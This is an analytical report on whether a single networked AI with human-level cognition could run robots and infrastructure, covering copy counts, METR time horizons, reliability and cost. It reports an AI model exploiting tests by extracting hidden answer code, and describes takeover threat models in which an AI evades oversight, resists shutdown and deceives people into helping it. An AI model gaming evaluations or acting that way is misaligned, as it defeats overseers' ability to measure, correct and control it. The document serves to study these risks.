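# Could one networked AI with human-level cognition run robots and infrastructure at scale? The capabilities it would need

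## The fear of one networked AI, and what it assumes

A common fear about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a single system, at least as clever as a person, could run on many computers at once. It would copy itself from server to server, rewrite its own program, break into power stations, waterworks and vehicles, and have automated factories build robots for it, all faster than people could respond. Whether this could happen depends on motors, spare parts and labour as well as software, and advances in software do not necessarily bring advances in the others. Whether an AI could do this is also a separate question from whether it would want to.

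### From fiction to argument

Writers imagined most of the parts long before engineers could build any of them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", factory-made workers kill almost everyone and then discover that they cannot make more of their kind because the recipe has been burned. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart. The best-known version is Skynet, the military network in the film *The Terminator* (1984), which attacks its makers with machines from automated factories. The problem in Čapek's play, who makes the next robot, remains a difficult one for the whole scenario.

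Outside fiction, the argument starts from intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines would set off a loop of improvement he called an intelligence explosion. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. His essay *Superintelligence* (2009) attributes humanity's dominance to its brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. If so, a machine with enough of the same ability might not need muscles either, but this inference is weaker than it looks because humans also had hands, and the inventions Bostrom credits to the intellect needed people to dig, cast and assemble them.

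The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, holds a strong form of the view. It says that AI can progress beyond human level, and that systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to systems that surpass people in science, economics and war. The heads of AI companies now write in similar terms. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that "powerful AI" might arrive within one to two years, and compared it to a country of 50 million geniuses (Fortune, 2026).

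By September 2026, news explainers were covering this fear. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a theoretical rogue AI that evades oversight, replicates itself, resists shutdown, attacks infrastructure and helps to build stronger versions of itself. The article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause such a loss of control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The list does not include robots or factories, and an AI would use all of these skills through a computer.

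They do appear in a scenario that American officials have rehearsed. In 2025 RAND, a research organisation, ran four two-hour exercises in which current and former officials and outside analysts played the president's most senior security advisers. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, water systems and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out, have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories. Many players thought that present capabilities would not be enough against such an attack, and that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents so widely spread.

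That is evidence about how prepared a government is, not how likely such an AI is, because the designers wrote the AI's abilities into the script. In the script, the AI also goes from wrecking systems to taking over factories in one week, which is a much bigger step than the timetable suggests.

### Models, copies and agents

The scenario centres on a model, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by training the model on text and other data, and save them as a file. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run many copies of the model at once.

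All copies of one model share the same weights, so they start with the same skills. Each has its own task and its own context, which is the text and data available to it while it works. One copy may have a pump manual in its context while another has a stack of invoices, and nothing passes between them unless one sends it to the other. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during the work, so what a copy learns stays in its context or in files it has saved. A thousand copies are therefore more like a thousand separate workers with the same training than like a single worker.

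A copy becomes an agent when someone gives it tools, such as a web browser or the control interface of a machine, and lets it pursue a task over many steps. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents as AI tools that can act on their own, and lists AI embodied in robots separately. Even a very capable agent may have no physical machine to control.

From here on, human-level cognition means the ability to do about any intellectual task that a person can do remotely from a computer. It does not require a body. The AI that Holden Karnofsky, a writer and philanthropist, describes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* likewise has no human body but can do anything a remote worker could. Amodei's powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* also exists only on computers, though it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment, and could in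 theory design robots for its own use.

A remote worker can order steel, watch a contractor through a camera and write the software for a robot arm, but she cannot tighten a bolt herself. An AI with human-level cognition is in the same position. It can affect the physical world only through people or through machines that already exist and accept commands. Smith and colleagues likewise assume that their rogue agent would act through computer systems and interfaces, at least at first.

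### Speed and numbers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes ways in which a machine could outdo people, two of which matter for a networked AI. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, each possibly no cleverer than a person, whose joint performance vastly outstrips any current cognitive system across many very general domains (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). Bostrom also describes quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). Many versions of the fear of a networked AI include quality superintelligence, but the fear does not depend on it.

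Working faster and adding more workers help with different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one, because the task does not divide well. A collective is strong at tasks that people can split up and work on at the same time, and it improves with more members or better organisation. However, communication between its parts takes time, and the guide describes companies and governments as slow-moving compared with the people in them.

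A very fast mind would face a different problem, because the outside world would seem extremely slow to it. Bostrom suggests that it might cope by being tiny or by living in a virtual environment. Neither would help an AI build a factory faster, since the concrete would take just as long to set.

Digital minds would have advantages over human groups. Bostrom lists components ten million times faster than neurons, easy editing and unlimited duplication. The speed figure compares hardware, and an AI built from such components need not think ten million times faster. Duplicates could also have well-aligned goals and, in some designs, shared memories. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so that in the long run all have the same reach. The popular picture leaves out the time this could take and combines a fast mind's reaction time with a crowd's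 reach in one system, assuming that the crowd acts as one.

### What the picture takes for granted

The scenario rests on eight assumptions. The AI has human-level cognition. It runs as many fast copies, which in Karnofsky's version eventually rival humanity in number. The copies act as one. The system can modify itself, either by changing its own instructions, memory, tools or weights or by training a successor. It controls infrastructure, which in practice means commanding industrial control systems (the computers, sensors and switches that run physical equipment). It has capable robots. It can build more of them through automated manufacturing. It can survive without people.

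Few of these assumptions imply the others. A model might reason as well as a good physicist but have no capable robots to direct, and car plants full of robots already run without general intelligence. The assumptions required depend on the feat, and "coordinating machines at scale" covers at least three feats of very different difficulty: disrupting systems that others run, operating them with human workers, and operating and expanding them without humans.

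| Assumption | Disrupting systems that others run | Operating them with human workers | Operating and expanding them with no humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level cognition | Skill at the attack is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Many fast copies | Helpful | Yes, for large systems | Yes |
| Unity among copies | While the attack lasts | Lasting | Lasting |
| Self-modification | No | Helpful | In some form, with no human engineers left |
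| Control of infrastructure | Access at weak points | Daily control | Daily control and all repairs |
| Capable robots | No | Few or none | For all physical work |
| Automated manufacture | No | No | Yes, including parts and materials |
| Survival without people | No | No | Yes |

Disruption requires the least capability. Someone who opens the right switches can black out a town without knowing how to keep a grid in balance, and an intruder can damage a system without controlling it for long. But an AI that takes down a regional grid may cut the power to its own servers, and it depends on the people it attacked to restore the supply.

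Running a system is harder, because the plant has to work every day and someone has to fix a pump when it fails. The AI could leave that work to people, an arrangement this report calls AI-directed human labour. This could come about without any crime. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps to let it control large numbers of robots. In his hostile scenario, the AI recruits human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of reward, and they rent servers and buy property for it. On paper, people would own everything, and the authorities might find it very hard to notice anything wrong.

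An AI would need the entire list of capabilities only to operate without humans. The standard term for a system at this level is self-sufficient AI, which means AI systems and machinery that could maintain and multiply themselves if no humans were left.

Arguments about AI's lack of a body often fail to separate these levels. Amodei answers the objection that his geniuses lack bodies by saying that they could take over existing robotic infrastructure, such as self-driving cars, or build a fleet of robots. Hijacking cars is disruption, and a skilled enough intruder could attempt it with the cars now on the road. Building a fleet takes factories, suppliers and either a workforce or robots good enough to replace one. RAND is also describing hijacking when it warns that millions of robots might one day be a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries. People would have to build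 and sell those robots first. RAND also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and thinks that existing security practice, properly applied, could reduce the danger.

### RAND's study of extinction

The most systematic attempt to list what an AI would need to cause human extinction is also from RAND. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute their own hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Social collapse did not count as extinction. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try,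 and considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

A RAND team judged that even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, blast, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors able to rebuild. Disease was harder to dismiss, although a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. In the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

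Climate change came closest to disproving the hypothesis. People could survive warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles. But industry can make far more potent greenhouse gases, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would leave no habitable refuge. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat but found it unclear what part an AI would play in causing it.

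The team drew four requirements from the three cases. The AI would need to have the objective of causing extinction and to gain control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching weapons. It would also need to persuade or deceive people into helping it and overlooking what it was doing, and to keep running without human maintainers. The team judged that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer calls each scenario "immensely challenging to carry out" and says none could happen by accident, but he thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

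Apart from the objective, which concerns motive, RAND's list has three items, and two of them, control of physical systems and survival without people, are also among the eight assumptions. The third, persuasion, is not, and it replaces the robots of the popular picture as the means of getting physical work done. According to the RAND report, an AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to act on the physical world. People can provide that assistance only while they are alive and working. The Sociable quotes the team's view that, once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down".

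The verdict applies only partly to the wider question. Extinction is harder to achieve than control. Conquerors have usually taken countries by breaking their ability to resist while most of the population survived, and an AI could run a great deal of infrastructure without killing anybody. The analysis also covers only three routes, worked out by three people, so it can't rule out a fourth. In one respect, though, extinction requires less than the popular picture does, because it doesn't need a growing population of robots. The greenhouse gases would come from the kind of chemical plants that people already build and staff, so an AI on that route would first need to direct and deceive a human workforce, and would have to manage without one only once the deaths began.

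## How close current AI comes to human-level cognition

In RAND's greenhouse-gas scenario, an AI would have to direct the workforce of a chemical plant. Most of that is desk work, but running physical operations takes more than knowledge of the field. It also requires long-term planning, learning on the job, lasting memory, handling surprises and very low error rates. The manager of a waterworks, for instance, orders pumps a year ahead because the maker needs months to build them. She learns which gauge reads high, remembers which contractor fitted a bad seal last spring, and has to act when the readings match no fault in the manual. She must also make thousands of small decisions with very few serious mistakes, because opening the wrong valve can contaminate a town's supply.

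Current AI is better at some of these abilities than others. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing non-profit METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that agents lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. She thought this explained why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even though they beat human experts at one-shot tasks. The lag is partly due to a copy's weights staying fixed while it works.

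### Time horizons

METR publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

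A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. For a long task, METR wants work that nobody can easily split, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

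*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces its growth from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May, METR reported horizons of "at least 16 hours" for 50 per cent success and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80 per cent for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

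The estimates have also become less certain. The interval around Mythos Preview's 16-hour estimate is wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because the model solved so many of the hardest tasks that few remained to show where it fails. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Choices in the analysis also matter more now. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to a fifth.

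Cheating is another problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model tried to exploit the tests more often than any public model that METR had run in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated these attempts that the result is a poor measure of its ability.

In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.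 METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

How much of this carries over to a waterworks is debatable. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites differences that METR itself had listed between its original tasks and real work: a computer can mark every answer, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes carry a penalty. A waterworks differs on each point, and its operators must deal with staff and suppliers, a limited stock of parts, and errors that nobody can undo.

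Witkin's conclusion goes too far, though. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The speed of improvement may therefore carry over to plant management, but an AI that can handle a week of programming can't necessarily handle a week of running pumps.

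### From half the time to nearly always

A control room cannot work with an operator who fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how an agent would do at stricter standards. He assumed that it has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, and that one failure ruins the whole task. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element. If H is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

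0.5^(t/H)

A task of length H succeeds half the time, and a task twice as long succeeds a quarter of the time. The longest task that an agent can complete with success rate p is H × ln(p)/ln(0.5). With H at 16 hours, the formula gives these limits:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
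| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes |

If a plant's staff do a hundred 14-minute jobs a day, an agent that replaced them at 99 per cent reliability would fail about once a day, and only 37 per cent of days would be free of failures. Many of those failures would be harmless, and alarms or colleagues would catch others. Still, operating a plant requires far higher reliability than attacking one, because an attacker who fails at one target can move on to the next.

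If the formula holds, the 99 per cent horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50 per cent horizon does. Ord put the delay at about four years when horizons doubled every seven months. At the recent pace of about four months per doubling, it would be two years.

However, the formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, already looks too generous. It gives Mythos Preview an 80 per cent horizon of 5.2 hours, but the measured figure was 3.1 hours. The gap was proportionally larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. The formula would have given about 93 minutes.

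One explanation is that the chance of failure falls as the work goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, κ, for how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is larger and falls if it is smaller. Every AI model had a κ below 1, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, while humans had a κ of about 0.37. Hamilton interprets this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an AI keeps making random errors. Larger models failed less overall but showed no sign of κ moving closer to the human value.

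Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he explains that agents should do better than his formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50 per cent horizon and worse on shorter ones. Their 99 per cent horizon should therefore be shorter than the formula predicts. A Weibull curve through Mythos Preview's two measured points puts its 99 per cent horizon at about two minutes, and METR's type of curve puts it at about four. The gap can be much wider when the curves are fitted to the full data, and Ord cites a twentyfold difference. METR publishes no 99 per cent figure because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

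The failure rate may only appear to fall as an agent works. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If each task has its own constant failure rate, successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easier kinds, so the overall curve flattens even if no agent becomes steadier as it works. A single curve of success against task length cannot distinguish this effect from a real fall in the failure rate.

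Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether an AI's failure rate is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at one task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar task twice as long, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. An analysis that Zhao cites found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which means that runs of the same task have the same outcome more often than a constant rate would produce. Zhao's own estimates for five leading models in METR's older data are evidence against a constant or falling failure rate, but the newer data are less clear, and all of this rests on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. The failure rate might rise during a task, or human time might be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an AI.

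METR's figures for GPT-5 fit the idea that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If that pattern holds elsewhere, running an agent again would not help with the tasks it always fails, but a plant's owner could find out which jobs it does dependably and keep people for the others. Partial automation would then be easier, and full automation harder, than one would expect from the average success rate.

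### Real work and real shops

AI companies' internal records show how well agents do real work rather than tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

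Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows it might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave the benchmark estimates three or four times longer, presumably because real work is messier.

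In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its general capability index.

Running a business for weeks puts more strain on memory and judgement. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine, which involves ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, and some models made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant behaviour from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not cluster around the time the model's context window filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented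 them.

In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, while Andon's staff restocked it on the AI's instructions. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told some of them to pay into an account that did not exist. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools did much better, but people could still talk them into bad deals. In January 2026, Cotra still listed running a profitable vending machine among the things Claude Opus 4.5 could not do.

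Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the losses are a poor guide to what an agent could earn today. The tendency to believe false stories matters more for a networked AI. A shop manager who believes a customer's false story loses a few dollars, but an AI directing thousands of workers would depend on reports from people who might be mistaken, lazy or trying to sabotage it.

### Unfamiliar settings

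ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well an AI learns in an unfamiliar situation. The AI enters a small game without instructions and has to work out by trial and error what its actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July.

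In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores that GPT-6 Astra received on the same day in September. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, which affect what information the model has during a game. The foundation considers 62.7 per cent the fair score for comparison with other companies' models, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

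The higher score also matters for a networked AI, because whoever ran it would use the best software available. The difference between the scores suggests that some failures of learning and memory come from the software around a model, and that engineers can fix them without changing the model's weights. Surprises in the games are still milder than those in real infrastructure, because an agent can explore a game freely and lose without consequences, while an operator cannot open valves at random to find out what they do.

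### When human-level cognition might arrive

Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years, partly because they are forecasting different milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks milestones such as an AI that can fully automate AI research and one that can do all digital tasks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that an intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. He expects AI to speed up its own development, and a heavily redacted METR study of Anthropic had just suggested that this had begun.

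In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and says he disagrees with AI Futures on this. According to Mother Jones, even most people in AI safety circles think the most extreme dangers are a few years away rather than a few months.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in April and May 2026, gives much later dates. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Together, the experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050. The survey's strict definition requires the AI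 to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could do the work of an ordinary remote employee well before meeting that standard. The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra appeared, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

Some sceptics doubt the approach as well as the dates. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that 50 per cent success at software tasks is a low bar, and that a general intelligence should also be able to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. He credits much of the recent progress to added tools such as code interpreters,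 and so doubts that larger models alone will continue the trend. For a networked AI, it matters little whether the ability comes from the model or its tools, as long as every copy has the same tools.

The disagreement is largely about whether progress on work that a computer can mark will carry over to work that it can't. Some of it does, since agents' success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but METR's judgement tasks suggest that it carries over unevenly. Doubts about how AI handles unfamiliar settings have become harder to defend since March, though Marcus's point about reliability still stands. AI could realistically do most remote work before 2030, but AI that could run a waterworks unattended would probably come later, because it would also have to handle rare cases where mistakes have serious consequences.

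## How many copies could run, and how much faster they would act

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) argues that an AI with only human-level cognition might be dangerous if it could do most remote work and enough copies of it could run at once. Karnofsky argued that the copies might come to outnumber people and command more resources, and compared them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Other writers had concentrated on a superintelligence that could invent weapons or manipulate people far better than any human.

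He estimated that whoever built the first such AI could use the same amount of computing power it took to train it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

### Karnofsky's sum

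Engineers count computing work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a model takes a certain number of FLOP once, and running a copy takes a certain number every second. Dividing the first by the second gives the running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

copy-years = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

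In a footnote, Karnofsky assumes 10^30 FLOP to train the model and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy. The compute used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

Karnofsky adapted both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing human-level AI might need. He assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, and that the training run is about ten times as large as her central estimate of what would be available in 2036, the date he assumes. Both differences raise the count. With her figures, the answer would be about 3 million copy-years, a hundredth of his. Karnofsky points out that her central assumptions would together give an even larger number than his, but at a later date, presumably because the training run would be far bigger by then.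 His figure is therefore a reasonable reading of the report for some year, but it is high for 2036.

### The same sum for a recent model

Suppose that training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's model Grok 4. Suppose also that the model has 100 billion active parameters, meaning the weights that it uses for each token, and that a copy writes 50 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Each active parameter takes about 2 FLOP per token, so the sum goes as follows:

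- 2 × 100 billion parameters = 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token
- 2 × 10^11 × 50 tokens a second = 10^13 FLOP per second for one copy
- 5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^13 = 5 × 10^13 seconds, or about 1.6 million copy-years

That is 200 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure. Running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power he assumed, but the training run is 2,000 times smaller. If the training had taken three months, the same chips could keep about 6 million copies running at once.

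The number of active parameters is a guess, because the leading companies rarely publish it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts it between 50 billion and 300 billion for GPT-5. The estimated number of copy-years falls from 3.2 million at the low end of that range to about half a million at the high end.

The calculation also assumes that the chips do useful arithmetic all the time. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak when they run a model for users, which would leave between 80,000 and 480,000 copy-years. The true loss is smaller, because chips also fall short of their peak during training. Much of the idle time comes from fetching data from memory. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the weights and the copy's stored context, and when the context is long, this can take longer than the arithmetic. An agent that keeps weeks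 of pump records in its context would therefore use a lot of chip time.

Long reasoning further reduces how much work the copies could do. Many recent models write out thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them solve harder problems. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if a model needs a hundred times more computing per task, its owner can either run 1 per cent as many tasks at once or run the same number of copies and have each take a hundred times as long. Either way, 1.6 million copy-years would do only as much work as 16,000 would without the extra computing. Karnofsky's argument depends on training a model taking vastly more computing than running it, and long reasoning shifts some of that computing from training to running.

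### From copies to workers

A copy that runs day and night is not equivalent to one employee, and estimates of how many workers AI models equal depend on the method of comparison. Epoch AI compared the tokens that OpenAI's models produced in 2025, about 19 trillion a day, with the number in a person's working day. If people think at around 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on METR's tasks that take a person an hour, and at that rate OpenAI had the equivalent of only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's gives about 100,000 workers.

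Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It covers only tasks AI can already do, but is still more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many tokens are equivalent to an hour of human work. Little of it comes from the chips, since all these figures are for roughly the same machines.

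*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI that matches expert researchers. It estimates that a single developer could run between 2 million and 200 million such AI researchers, assuming they would cost about as much to run as today's AI.

More chips raise all of these numbers. Once a company has trained a model, doubling its computing power doubles the number of copies it can run, as Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a year's growth in computing power and efficiency could allow 25 times as many copies of a model, if its abilities stayed the same.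 But companies seldom keep a model's abilities the same, because customers want better models, which tend to use more computing power per task.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives a range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of digital minds active at once by 2030. The number depends on what share of the world's chips they get and on whether each needs as much computing power as a small language model or as much as a human brain. Epoch AI (2026) reported in October that the computing power now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Millions of copies look realistic in the near term, and hundreds of millions are possible if each one needs little computing power.

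### What the copies would cost

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses METR's data on several models to calculate what they cost per hour of human work, dividing the cost of a task by the time it takes a person. At their most economical task lengths, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and it failed half of them. Ord warns that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high.

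If the first AI with human-level cognition also has to work at the limit of its abilities, it could cost more than the people it might replace, in which case nobody would run 300 million copies. Prices from October 2026 give a rough idea of the cost. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test in which agents answer questions from scanned financial records, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $328 for about 25 hours of running time, or $13 an hour, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $3 an hour. At those rates, running 300 million copies day and night would cost about $8 trillion a year with Sol and $35 trillion with Opus, which is roughly the size of the American economy. These are list prices, and a company with its own chips would pay less. But the most capable models can cost even more. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents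 with the open model GLM.

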